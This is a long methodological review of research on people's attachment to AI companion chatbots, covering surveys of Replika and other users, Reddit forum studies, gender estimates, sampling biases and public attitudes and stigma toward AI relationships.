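In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who said they interacted with AI for social purposes, regardless of which product they used. Of these, 74.9% named a general-purpose assistant as their companion, 19.7% a companion app and 5.4% an AI built into a social media platform.

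Those shares partly reflect how participants were recruited. Banks, who first reported the survey in *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025), recruited 400 people through Prolific and found that most of them talked about general-purpose assistants. She then added 100 users of Character.AI and Replika, and finally 20 people from Reddit forums. Without these additions, the share naming a companion app would presumably have been even lower. Participants also had to paste in two conversations with their companion, which probably put off people with the most to hide.

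Sahandi and Banks used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They settled on five groups, shown here with average scores on seven-point scales:

| Profile | Share of sample | Sense of bond with the AI | Feeling of closeness and care | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.69 | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.46 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
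| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.28 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.87 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.57 | 2.67 | 4.05 |

The most bonded users were the least lonely, contrary to the usual stereotype. But group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, compared with 34% of the variation in closeness and care. The closeness questions asked how interacting with the AI affected people's feelings of connection, so they overlap with the questions that defined the groups. The loneliness questions included how often people lacked companionship, and someone with an AI companion might answer "rarely" because of it. The bonded group contained only about 30 people.

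In this sample, the bonded group scored highest for both practical motives and closeness, and its members did not, on average, believe that the AI could feel. Asking people whether they see a chatbot as a tool *or* a companion, as some surveys do, may therefore miss some of the most attached users.

### Replika users who reported almost no harm

Guingrich and Graziano (2023), in *Chatbots as Social Companions*, surveyed 82 Replika users in January and February 2023, recruiting them from Replika's Reddit forum. For comparison, they recruited 135 British and American non-users through Prolific. Everyone received $4. Users rated how Replika had affected three parts of their lives, and non-users read a description of the app and imagined how it would affect theirs.

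On a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), users rated Replika's effect on their social interactions at an average of 5.16, on their relationships with family and friends at 4.84, and on their self-esteem at 5.57. Almost none gave a score below the neutral 4, and nobody chose "very harmful". Non-users' averages were 3.86, 3.80 and 4.15. In written answers, 82% of users described only positive effects and 5% only negative ones. Non-users were more often negative, and some were contemptuous. One wrote that chatbot relationships were for people "who cannot make real friends".

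These ratings are good evidence that many people on the forum valued Replika, but not that it seldom does harm, because someone who had a bad experience and deleted the app would probably have left the forum too. Members may also have rated Replika favourably to defend a relationship they knew outsiders mocked. A favourable rating can hide mixed feelings. One user wrote that time with the chatbot was a reminder of human contact, and of "things that I really miss", which made them "truly sad".

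The timing may also have affected the answers. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) recounts how the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika on 3 February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. The app then abruptly lost its erotic role-play, which distressed many users. Some of the 82 may have answered before this and others after.

### Why people start

Estimates of how many people come to chatbots for company depend heavily on where researchers recruit. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 people through CloudResearch Connect, another paid survey site. All of them had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Curiosity about the technology made up 31% of their reasons for starting, entertainment 26%, creative projects 18% and companionship 12%. People could tick several reasons, and these figures seem to be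 shares of all the reasons ticked, so more than 12% of participants may have wanted company.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result from 666 adults in China, recruited through communities of AI companion users on Weibo and Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Role interaction or a virtual romantic partner was the main purpose for 33.6%, psychological support or self-disclosure for another 33.6%, and emotional companionship for 17.1%. Only 10.4% mainly wanted casual chat or relief from boredom. People who join a community for AI companions are likely to take them more seriously than people who do surveys for money. The Chinese questionnaire also had no option for curiosity, the most common reason in the American one.

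People's reasons for using chatbots can change after they start, but not always towards companionship. Among the American users, companionship fell slightly from 12% of reasons for starting to 10% of reasons for continuing. Curiosity fell from 31% to 21%, and practical help became more prominent. This is weak evidence that users don't become attached over time, since someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may still say they use it because it is useful.

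Freedom from judgement is harder to count because it is mixed with other motives. One American user, for example, turned to a chatbot when lonely because it felt safe and would not judge them. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* suggests that a chatbot would appeal to socially anxious people because it is always available, does not directly judge them and lets them control the pace. People who dread being judged may be especially likely to confide in a chatbot and less likely than others to tell a researcher about it, which could bias research.

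Improving social skills made up 7% of the American users' reasons for starting. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) notes that people had this motive before chatbots, and used role-playing games, dating apps and online communities to rehearse social situations and try out identities.

Grief, trauma and illness appear as motives mostly in written answers. Some of Guingrich and Graziano's participants had turned to Replika after a death or abusive relationships, and one used it while recovering from surgery. A woman with complex post-traumatic stress disorder valued it as a safe place to explore her sexuality after sexual trauma, although she also had good human friends. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with physical limitations sought support from Replika. None of these surveys measured how many users are bereaved or disabled, so these cases show that the motives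 exist but not how common they are.

Reports of sexual and romantic interest vary most. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* reports that roughly half of Replika users are in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that romantic and sexual conversation was rare among their participants. Some of this difference must come from the product, since Replika offers a romantic partner as a type of relationship. People may also be less willing to write about sex in a university survey than to choose "partner" in an app.

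### Traits that predict attachment and dependence

How a person sees the chatbot predicts attachment and dependence better than loneliness does. The table gives the main results. A correlation (r) or standardised coefficient (β) of 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large, and d is the difference between groups in standard deviations.

| Trait or perception | What it predicts | Size | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
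| Seeing the chatbot as humanlike | Emotional dependence | β = 0.39 | Liu, Shih and colleagues |
| Feeling free, capable and connected when using it | Emotional dependence | β = 0.32 | Liu, Shih and colleagues |
| Loneliness | Emotional dependence | r = 0.19; β = 0.02 after adjustment | Liu, Shih and colleagues |
| Loneliness | Longer chatbot sessions | r = 0.10 | Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes |
| Belief that artificial beings have a spirit | Using Replika, not ChatGPT | d = 0.76 | Manoli and colleagues |
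| General tendency to see machines as humanlike | Using Replika, not ChatGPT | d = 0.50 | Manoli and colleagues |
| Openness to experience | Using Replika, not ChatGPT | d = 0.43 | Manoli and colleagues |

The two largest coefficients for dependence are probably inflated. One item on the humanlikeness scale is about feeling that the AI "truly cares about me", and one on the dependence scale is about feeling that it "really understands me as a person". Anyone who agrees with the first is likely to agree with the second, whatever causes dependence. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people may come to see a chatbot as humanlike after growing attached to it.

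Loneliness may change how people respond to a chatbot that meets their needs. In the Chinese sample, the association between having these needs met and dependence on the chatbot was stronger among lonely users (0.41) than among less lonely ones (0.23). But the difference was smaller and no longer significant when Liu, Shih and colleagues looked only at users of the five named companion platforms, so it may not be robust.

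People who worry about being abandoned or unloved, a trait psychologists call attachment anxiety, also seem drawn to chatbots. Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, surveyed 361 people on Prolific, aged either 18 to 24 or 48 to 54. Those with more attachment anxiety were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than people, though this falls short of being attached to one. Loneliness also predicted finding chatbots easier, but only in the younger group, and the difference between the age groups was statistically marginal.

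Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications and found many other traits associated with heavier or more dependent use, including social anxiety, depressive symptoms, low self-esteem and escapism. Only 22 of the publications reported empirical findings of this kind, and Yan judged that none could firmly establish cause. Most were one-off surveys, often of students, and several measured reliance on AI for studying rather than emotional bonds.

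### People who tried a chatbot and left

All these surveys recruited current or recent users, and several set a minimum period of use. This helps researchers get informed answers, but it excludes many people. Of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 72% had tried an AI companion, but only 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% daily, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Requiring use at least a few times a month would exclude more than a quarter of those who had tried a companion, and requiring daily use would exclude about four in five.

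Minimum periods of use also exclude newcomers. The Chinese sample had no such minimum, and 7% of its users had used AI companions for less than a month and another 23% for one to three months. A three-month minimum would have excluded about 30% of these users, in addition to everyone who had already quit.

A survey of current users would miss both people who left because they no longer needed an AI partner and people who left because they felt harmed. Some participants in Chen and Hiniker's interviews relied less on their AI partner once exams were over or their social life had improved, and one deleted the app after about two months because they no longer needed the distraction. Others left because the relationship took too much time, or found they had run out of things to talk about. One described the relationship as unhealthy.

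Surveying only current users could greatly distort estimates of harm. Suppose that 100 people start using a companion app and 20 of them feel worse for it. If 15 of those 20 quit within a month, along with 20 of the other 80, a survey of the remaining 65 would find five people who felt worse, or 8% instead of 20%. If contented users were more likely to quit than unhappy ones, the survey would exaggerate the harm instead. Researchers can't tell from current users alone which case is closer to the truth.

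Users quitting can also make it look as if people change over time. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had used Character.AI for longer used it more intensely (a coefficient of 0.25), and suggested that use might lead to heavier use. The same pattern would appear if nobody's use changed and light users quit sooner. Guingrich and Graziano found that longer-standing Replika users rated it as slightly more beneficial, which would also happen if people who got little from it stopped using it. They called for data on past users, to distinguish those who stopped because the chatbot was useless from those who stopped because it had helped them enough to return to other people.

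## Studies of online communities

People who stop using a chatbot often leave their posts about it online. These posts are dated and were written for other users, not in response to a researcher's questions. Most forum studies of attachment use Reddit, a website divided into topic forums called subreddits, where members write under pseudonyms and vote one another's posts up or down.

Researchers must first choose which posts to collect. Reddit's official data service returns at most 1,000 posts per request, so some teams take the most popular ones. Others search archived copies of Reddit for keywords, or download whole forums and discard most of what they find. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, researchers scraped 260 subreddits and ended up with quotations from 59. Most teams can't read everything they collect, so they use software to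 group posts with similar wording, or have a language model label each post following written instructions.

### The MIT analysis of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit that had more than 27,000 members at the time of the study. Despite its name, the subreddit welcomes people with AI partners of any gender. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, answered 19 questions about each post, such as its emotional tone, how the relationship began and what harms the poster described.

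To check the labels, the team had a second model, GPT-5-nano, repeat the task. On questions with a single answer, the two models' labels had an average correlation of 0.52. On questions that allowed several answers, the average overlap was 0.51, meaning that about half of the labels given to a post by either model were given by both. This is only moderate agreement, so a different model could have changed the smaller percentages substantially. Two models can also agree because they misread a post in the same way.

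| Label | Share of all 1,506 posts |
|---|---|
| Relationship began unintentionally | 10.2% |
| Relationship began deliberately | 6.5% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Clear overall benefit | 25.4% |
| Clear overall harm | 3.0% |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about reality | 4.6% |
| Avoidance of human relationships | 4.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |
| Single, or no mention of a human partner | 72.1% |
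| Human partner knows about the AI partner | 4.1% |
| AI partner kept secret from human partner | 0.7% |

Most posters said nothing on any given subject, and the paper sometimes treats their silence as an answer. According to its summary, 71.0% reported no negative effects, but the actual result is that 71.0% of posts didn't mention any. About a fifth of the posts were mainly for sharing pictures, often of the member and the AI as a couple. Someone posting such a picture has no particular reason to mention harm, even if the relationship is making them miserable.

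Posts describing a clear benefit outnumbered those describing a clear harm by about eight to one, but fewer than a third of posts gave any overall verdict. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that the forum welcomes favourable accounts and that people with bad experiences may have left. Still, some posts describe serious trouble. One member, who had attempted suicide after opening up to people who then abandoned them, was relying on an AI companion to prevent suicide and self-harm.

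The figures on human partners are the easiest to misread. The 72.1% combines people who said they were single with people who did not mention a partner, yet the paper's summary states that "72.1% of users are single". A married woman who posted a picture of her AI boyfriend without mentioning her husband would count towards that figure. The technology site Dataconomy mistakenly treated the 4.1% whose partners knew as a sign that secrecy was common. Only 0.7% of posts, or about 11, described hiding the AI from a human partner, compared with about 62 that described a partner who knew. These counts do not show that most members are open with their partners either, because people hiding an AI relationship have good reason not to mention it in public.

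### Attachments that people say they did not plan

Of the posts that explained how a relationship began, about 60% described an unplanned start. Most of these users had been using the chatbot for practical tasks, and others had come for entertainment or out of curiosity. One had worked with a chatbot for several months on creative projects and poetry. Another had opened a ChatGPT account "to see what all the fuss was about", then started adding emoji and endearments, and finally named the chatbot.

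Interviews give similar results. None of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* had set out to form a romantic relationship with an AI. Three had started with tasks such as job applications and four with writing or role-play. But the study recruited them from companion communities, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and from TikTok accounts about AI companionship, so the evidence is not entirely independent.

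Forum posts may exaggerate how many relationships with AI began unplanned. Pataranutaporn and colleagues noticed that new members introduced themselves in similar ways, stressing that the relationship had developed "organically" and often denying that they were lonely or desperate. One wrote, "I'm not lonely. I have a family, hobbies, social connections". People who expect to be seen as desperate may prefer to describe the relationship as an accident, and may come to remember it that way.

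The product matters too. In the MIT sample, 36.7% of posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. People can easily start using ChatGPT without wanting a companion, whereas many who download Replika presumably want one. Replika users also have their own forums.

As more people hear about AI partners, more of these relationships may begin deliberately. Chris, a moderator of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, told the technology news site Information Age that his relationship grew out of conversations about car restoration and music production, but his sister and her husband asked him to help them set up companions. He thought people who already knew someone with an AI partner tended to start deliberately, while others became attached unexpectedly.

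Data from the forum cannot show how likely chatbot users are to form an unplanned attachment, because people who use ChatGPT for work every day and feel nothing for it have no reason to join. Williams, in *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*, accurately reported for MIT Technology Review the study's finding that many members had formed relationships unintentionally. But the word "easy" in the headline implies that this is likely for chatbot users in general.

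### What people discuss in other companion forums

In forums for particular products, people write more about problems. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, started with 1.38 million posts from 60 subreddits. They kept only those that explicitly described the poster's own romantic or sexual relationship with an AI, using software that looked for phrases such as "my AI partner" near other words about companions or relationships. This left 3,383 posts from 24 subreddits, written between 2017 and 2025. They then set aside 91 with no common theme.

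Only 6% of the remaining posts were mainly about love and satisfaction. Technical problems accounted for 31%, platform rules such as filters on sexual content for 26%, and unwanted behaviour by the chatbot for 20%. The other 17% were about users' own behaviour and its consequences, including compulsive use and shame.

The software assigned each post to a single topic, so the 6% does not mean that few of these people were happy with their AI partners. One user complained that a Replika "wife" was repetitive and forgetful, asked how to make her more lifelike, and added that "she has my heart". Chang and colleagues use this post as an example of technical issues.

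Five forums for Replika and Character.AI users supplied 93.6% of the posts, and people presumably visit a product's forum more often when something breaks. The share of affectionate posts fell over the years, but this does not show that individuals grew less attached, because more than 90% of authors appeared in the data only once.

In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) examined how much of the discussion in companion forums is about people's own relationships. Fabes searched Reddit for 21 terms, such as "soulmate" and "can't live without", which should have favoured posts about attachment. Three language models labelled each of 5,504 posts from eight communities, and Fabes used the majority label. Only 45% of the posts were about the poster's own bot, and 18% were mainly about the poster's relationship with it.

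Of the 970 posts in which people described their own relationships, about 46% were mainly about companionship, about 46% about romance, and 8% about sexual content. The 8% figure is a poor guide to how often people use chatbots for sex because, as Fabes points out, some forums ban explicit material, people may censor themselves, and each post could have only one main topic. In the private Character.AI chats that Zhang and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of sessions included romantic or intimate role-play.

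Of the same 970 posts, 37% expressed positive feelings, 26% mixed feelings and 18% negative ones. Fabes argues that people defending themselves against stigma would hide their doubts, so the frequency of mixed feelings is evidence against the posts being a performance. This is reasonable, though people may find it easier to admit doubts to sympathetic readers, and the argument does not apply to those who do not post. Romance posts were the least negative, and Fabes suggests that people in unhappy AI romances may not post about them.

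### Why the forum looks mostly female

In population surveys, men use chatbots for company about as much as women do, or slightly more, but women appear to be the majority on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. In *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship*, Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026) identified about 3,000 members who had posted or commented there more than five times. They then collected more than 67,000 posts that these members had made across about 2,000 subreddits since January 2023.

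Reddit does not provide members' gender, so Coppolillo and Ferrara used a classifier that predicts it from the wording of a post. They gave each person the label their posts received most often, and about 63% were labeled female. As a check, they compared the majority gender in each subreddit with an outside dataset. The two agreed 67% of the time, not much better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The check also did not test the labels given to individual people.

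An inaccurate classifier could overstate or understate the share of women. Suppose it correctly labels 67% of women and 67% of men. If it labels 63% of a group as female, the true share would be about 88%, because equal error rates move the measured share of any majority towards half. But if it correctly labels 90% of women and mislabels 40% of men as women, the true share would be 46%. The classifier could plausibly mislabel men in this way, since a man writing tenderly about a partner may use words that it associates with women. Coppolillo and Ferrara stress that it estimates how people present themselves in writing, which may differ from their gender identity.

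Classifier error is probably not the whole explanation. Eleven of the 13 interviewees in *Large Language Lovers* identified themselves as women. But they were a small group of volunteers, and women may be more willing than men to give interviews about relationships.

Reddit's general audience cannot explain the result either, because its users are disproportionately male, according to Fabes. On other platforms, the audience may matter a great deal. *Open AI-Romance with ChatGPT, Ready for Your Cyborg Lover?* (2024) describes how romance with ChatGPT spread on RedNote, where 88.8% of users were female, according to an industry report. Researchers who recruit there can expect mostly women, whatever the gender balance among people with AI partners.

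Men and women may use different products and post in different places. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI mostly discuss ChatGPT, and the forum's name may put off men with AI girlfriends. A sister forum, r/MyGirlfriendIsAI, contained only one post when Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked. Some men may post in forums for particular apps instead, and others may not post at all.

Men and women may also form different kinds of bonds. *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities* (Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) found that women in three companion subreddits treated chatbots as humanlike more than men did. Men's lead in Elon University's survey came largely from amusement, which gives people little reason to join a forum about relationships. Men also reported slightly more romantic chat, but some may have had only brief exchanges that never led to a lasting bond.

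Women may also be more willing than men to write about an AI partner, or more comfortable in a forum where members introduce their partners and reassure one another. None of these studies could test this, because none recruited men and women with AI partners independently of the forums and recorded which of them posted.

The forum and survey findings could both be accurate. Elon's figure implies that several million Americans have used AI for romantic chat, while Coppolillo and Ferrara studied about 3,000 people. Women could easily be a majority of that smaller group even if most Americans who use AI for romantic chat are men. The forum is good evidence against the idea that AI romance is confined to lonely men, but poor evidence that most people with AI partners are women.

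### Filters within forums

*How I Found (Some) Empathy for the AI Boyfriend Community* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) reports that only vetted members could comment on many posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and that its writer did not pass the approval process. Vetting keeps out people who come to mock, but it may also keep out sceptics and former users with complaints.

The forum's moderators ban politics, posts that are less than 95% human-written (except in designated threads), and talk of AI sentience. Chris told Information Age that some early members had claimed their AIs were conscious or even telepathic. One interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* said that people who raise such ideas on Reddit are told they are mentally ill, and the researchers found that this had driven the two camps apart. The MIT team's software labelled 4.6% of the forum's posts as showing confusion about reality,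 but its rules exclude some of the posts most likely to show it.

Moderators can influence surveys too. *Large Language Lovers* asked three moderators to approve its questionnaire. The versions posted in two subreddits left out questions about how humanlike the companion seemed, because of concerns that these questions implied AI consciousness. Open recruitment also drew so much spam and so many implausible answers that the study kept only 43 of 502 responses.

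Most members post little or nothing. The 3,000 active users Coppolillo and Ferrara studied were about a tenth of the forum's followers at the time. New members often said they had read the forum for a long time before introducing themselves, so some people who now only read it may be just as attached as those who post.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed the top-ranked posts, so members' votes acted as another filter, probably favouring charming pictures and moving stories over dull or awkward ones. *Large Language Lovers* covers the newest posts as well as the most popular, along with nearly 40,000 comments. This sample better captures everyday discussion, but it still misses people who read without posting or commenting.

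Ridicule can drive people out of online communities after they have posted. Interviewees in *Large Language Lovers* tended to prefer private or invite-only groups because they feared harassment in public ones, and in one post in the MIT sample, a member told harassers that people were leaving because of them. Ridicule can also lead people to a community, as it did for another member who discovered the forum through a hateful post about it elsewhere on Reddit and was relieved to find "people like me".

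Some people may delete their posts after others mock them, but none of these studies counted how many. Reddit's official service does not return the text of deleted posts, but an archive may hold an earlier copy. Chang and colleagues, who used an archive, discarded about 9% of their original posts because both the title and the text were missing. Users may have deleted some of these and moderators may have removed others, or the archive may have had gaps.

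### What forums show well

Forums can reach people who tell nobody offline about their attachment to an AI. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote that it had been "absolutely impossible to share this part of my life" with colleagues, family or friends. Someone like this might refuse an interview and give a guarded answer to a survey, yet describe the relationship at length under a pseudonym. Such posts show what some people hide and why hiding it hurts, but not how many people conceal an attachment.

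Forums also preserve what people wrote before anyone knew an event would matter. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, withdrew GPT-4o, the model that many members preferred for their AI partners. *Large Language Lovers* found that the tone on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had been growing slightly more positive before the release and became steadily more negative afterwards. Some of this reversal may come from the sampling, since the researchers collected the newest posts in the autumn, and the later part of their record probably contained more ordinary posts and fewer popular ones. But about a third of the discussion concerned model changes or ways of coping with them, and Chang and colleagues found similar complaints about updates among Replika and Character.AI users.

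## What the public thinks of people attached to chatbots

Many people who are attached to a chatbot expect others to look down on them. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who felt ashamed after watching mocking videos had also read comments saying that people use AI "because no one loves them". A participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) who had healthy relationships kept encountering "the assumption that you must not be able to get along with people". Some people clearly do say such things, but a few harsh comments can strongly affect the person reading them, whatever most people think. Researchers therefore also need to ask members of the public for their views.

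Surveys tend to mix three attitudes. People may believe that relying on a chatbot for company is harmful, believe that anyone who does it is deficient (for example, deluded or unable to make friends), or want to avoid or mock such a person. Only the last two are stigma. A woman can believe that a chatbot is making her brother lonelier without thinking any less of him.

### Beliefs about harm

The best survey evidence is about harm. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults from Pew's probability panel. Respondents said whether chatbots do more to hurt or to help people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress.

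| Support with | Respondents | Hurt | Help | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | All adults | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| Depression | All adults | 36% | 17% | 33% |
| Stress | All adults | 29% | 22% | 31% |
| Loneliness | Aged 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% |
| Loneliness | Aged 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% |
| Loneliness | Aged 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% |
| Loneliness | Aged 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% |

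Twice as many Americans expect chatbots to harm lonely users as expect them to help, but those who expect harm are not a majority. About four in ten adults are unsure or think chatbots neither help nor hurt.

Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group, yet they were the most likely to say chatbots hurt lonely people. This was mostly because older people were less sure. Among those who took a side, 68% of adults under 30 and 74% of those aged 65 and over chose "hurt".

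White adults were the most negative about using chatbots for loneliness (43% said it hurts and 16% said it helps), while Asian adults were positive on balance (25% hurts, 37% helps). Black adults (30% hurts, 21% helps) and Hispanic adults (35% hurts, 23% helps) fell in between. White respondents also report less companion use than Black or Hispanic respondents. White adults may use companions less, but those who do may also be less willing to admit it if the people around them disapprove more.

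According to the full report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, all but 126 respondents answered online, so these answers are probably fairly candid. But the question was about chatbots' effects on people rather than the kind of people who use them. It also did not mention friendship or romance, and mentioning either might have drawn harsher answers.

People report much less harm in their own lives. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 7% of adults said chatbots hurt their relationships, 6% said they helped and 35% said they did neither. Most people who use chatbots do not use them for company, so these figures don't show that the public is wrong about lonely users.

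### Pity and contempt in YouTube comments

Online comments come closer to showing what people think of the users themselves. For *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* (2026), Shekhar and Mabaso collected 8,757 comments on a video about AI companions by the Australian television programme *60 Minutes*. The video starts with a retired American professor who calls her AI companion her husband, and ends with the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot.

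Software that scores the emotional tone of words classified 39% of the comments as positive, 35% as negative and 26% as neutral. The nearly even split between positive and negative may not reflect what commenters thought of the users, because a comment such as "this is so sad" sounds negative whether the writer despises the professor or grieves for the boy, and the software could not reliably detect sarcasm.

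Shekhar and Mabaso also used a program that grouped comments by vocabulary. The group they labelled ridicule, disbelief and scepticism contained 2.7% of comments. That share is a poor estimate of how much mockery there was, because "pathetic" was typical of a larger group about social decline (9.1%) and "sick" was typical of one about religion and the need for help (11.6%).

The two researchers then read 527 comments from the most popular threads, which contain both stigma and concern. One commenter judged users' character, writing that they "just want selfish, instant gratification" and "sound delusional". Another, who seems to have pitied users, accused companies of "targeting lonely vulnerable people" and called this "borderline criminal". Others defended AI companionship from experience, including one who liked AI because, unlike an ex-partner, it did not abuse them mentally.

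Shekhar and Mabaso stress that the comments do not represent public opinion. The comments do not represent the video's audience either, since there was roughly one for every 205 of its about 1.8 million views, and people with strong feelings were presumably more likely to write. Some commenters used AI companions themselves. The researchers could not see commenters' ages or countries, or any comments that moderators had removed, which may have included the most abusive ones. The comments are good evidence that AI companion users who read about themselves online will meet contempt, but not of how many people feel it.

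### Dating an AI user, and infidelity

In Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*, two in five single Americans aged 18 to 39 said they would refuse to date someone who uses an AI companion app. Among women aged 18 to 24, the figure was 51%. These figures are the closest thing to a measure of avoidance, but Match has an interest in the result because it owns Tinder, Hinge and other dating apps, which compete with AI companions for single people's time. It surveyed about 1,000 people in April and May 2026, but its summary doesn't include the exact question or explain how it recruited them.

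Even if the figure is accurate, refusing to date someone is weak evidence of stigma. People rule out partners over religion, smoking or plans for children, but would happily have the same people as friends or colleagues. Asking whether they would work with an AI companion user, or live next door to one, would be a better test. Some of the singles may also have worried that an AI companion would compete with them for their partner's attention.

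Polls suggest that a sizeable minority of Americans consider romantic or sexual exchanges with a chatbot to be infidelity. Vice's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners With AI* covers a study by the Kinsey Institute and the website DatingAdvice.com, which surveyed 2,000 American singles aged 18 to 91, according to the website Sex and Psychology. Nearly a third said that sexting with an AI was infidelity, and 29% said the same of a romantic connection with one. More than twice as many, 72%, objected to sexting with another human, though Vice describes bots as "just a step behind" people as a threat to relationships. In a separate poll, Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI*, 24% of Americans and 36% of Generation Z said that flirting with AI counts as cheating.

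Someone who calls an AI romance cheating is treating the AI as a rival, which is almost the opposite of dismissing the relationship as pathetic. These polls therefore provide little evidence about stigma, but they suggest another reason for secrecy. Many of the young adults in *Secret Soulmates* who hid part of an AI relationship from their human partner may have feared an argument about cheating more than ridicule.

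### What experiments could show

An experiment could measure stigma more directly by asking readers what they think of a person in a short description, or vignette, with one detail varied at random. For example, the vignette might describe a 34-year-old nurse who spends an hour each evening writing in a diary, messaging a friend abroad or talking to an AI companion, depending on the version. Readers would rate her competence, warmth and mental health, and say whether they would want her as a colleague. Because each reader gets a version at random, any difference in the ratings must come from the changed detail or from what readers infer from it.

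People who read a description of a woman with an AI companion may assume she has no friends. Researchers could separate the stigma of using a chatbot from the stigma of being lonely by mentioning in half of the descriptions that she has several close friends. Experiments of this kind on AI friends or partners are scarce, if any exist. The contemptuous non-users in Guingrich and Graziano's survey were giving opinions about Replika, not judging otherwise identical people.

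The most closely related experiments are about using AI at work. In research described in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used. The researchers then asked 1,215 people to judge others from brief descriptions, and PsyPost concludes in its headline that using AI may hurt people socially.

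Some experiments on AI at work cannot measure such a penalty. *The New Social Image* (2026) used videos of a team lead working with an AI system, and varied how competent and proactive the system was. Every version included the AI, so the study could not compare a team lead working with AI to the same lead working without it.

The penalty for using AI at work may not extend to companionship. A manager may think an employee who uses AI is avoiding effort the company pays for, but people aren't paid to make friends. Observers are more likely to question the sanity or social skills of someone in an AI romance than their diligence. This judgement could be much harsher than the one at work, or milder if people see the relationship as a private matter. Still, it seems relevant that people who expected to be judged for using AI at work were less willing to disclose it, even when the workplace was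 imaginary.

Using a chatbot at all seems to carry little stigma, since few of the non-users in Pew's February survey gave fear of being judged as a reason, while 83% cited lack of interest and 79% cited worries about personal information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). But people who aren't interested in chatbots have little cause to think about being judged for using one.

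### Whether stigma fades as use spreads

Online dating is a useful comparison because it too was once widely seen as a last resort. In 2005, 29% of American internet users agreed that people who use online dating sites are desperate. That share fell to 21% in 2013 (Pew Research Center, 2013) and 19% in 2015 (Pew Research Center, 2016). Among all adults, it was 23% in both 2013 and 2015. The share of internet users who thought online dating was a good way to meet people rose from 44% in 2005 to 59% in 2013 (Pew Research Center, 2013).

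Growing use explains little of this change. The share of internet users who had tried a dating site was 11% in both 2005 and 2013, and 14% in 2015. In Pew Research Center's 2015 survey, 16% of people who had dated online called online daters desperate, compared with 24% of those who hadn't. Given that gap, a three-point rise in use would account for only about a quarter of a point of the ten-point drop. Most of the change probably took place among people who had never dated online. They may have become more tolerant because they knew someone who had, as the share of people who knew an online dater rose from 31% in 2005 to 42% in 2013.

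Worry about online dating has lasted longer. In 2015, 58% of adults thought it more dangerous than other ways of meeting people. *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (SSRS, 2026) found that 37% of adults had used a dating site or app by January 2026. Yet 43% still thought it unsafe to meet someone from one in person, up from 39% two years earlier, and 37% thought relationships that begin online are less successful. SSRS did not ask whether online daters are desperate, but the older figures suggest that contempt can decline while concern persists.

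Attachment to chatbots may not follow the same course as online dating. A couple who met online can live like any other couple, and their friends may forget how they met, but an AI partner is still an AI however long the relationship lasts. Familiarity with chatbots has not obviously made young people more tolerant either, judging by young women's answers to Match.

Acceptance may also depend on the audience. Pang and colleagues found that AI romance was becoming more visible but was still stigmatized in most offline settings. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), another interview study, found no evidence of stigma, and its participants shared their AI romances enthusiastically on social media. But people who post openly about an AI partner probably expect a friendly response, and those who expect ridicule would be harder for researchers to find.

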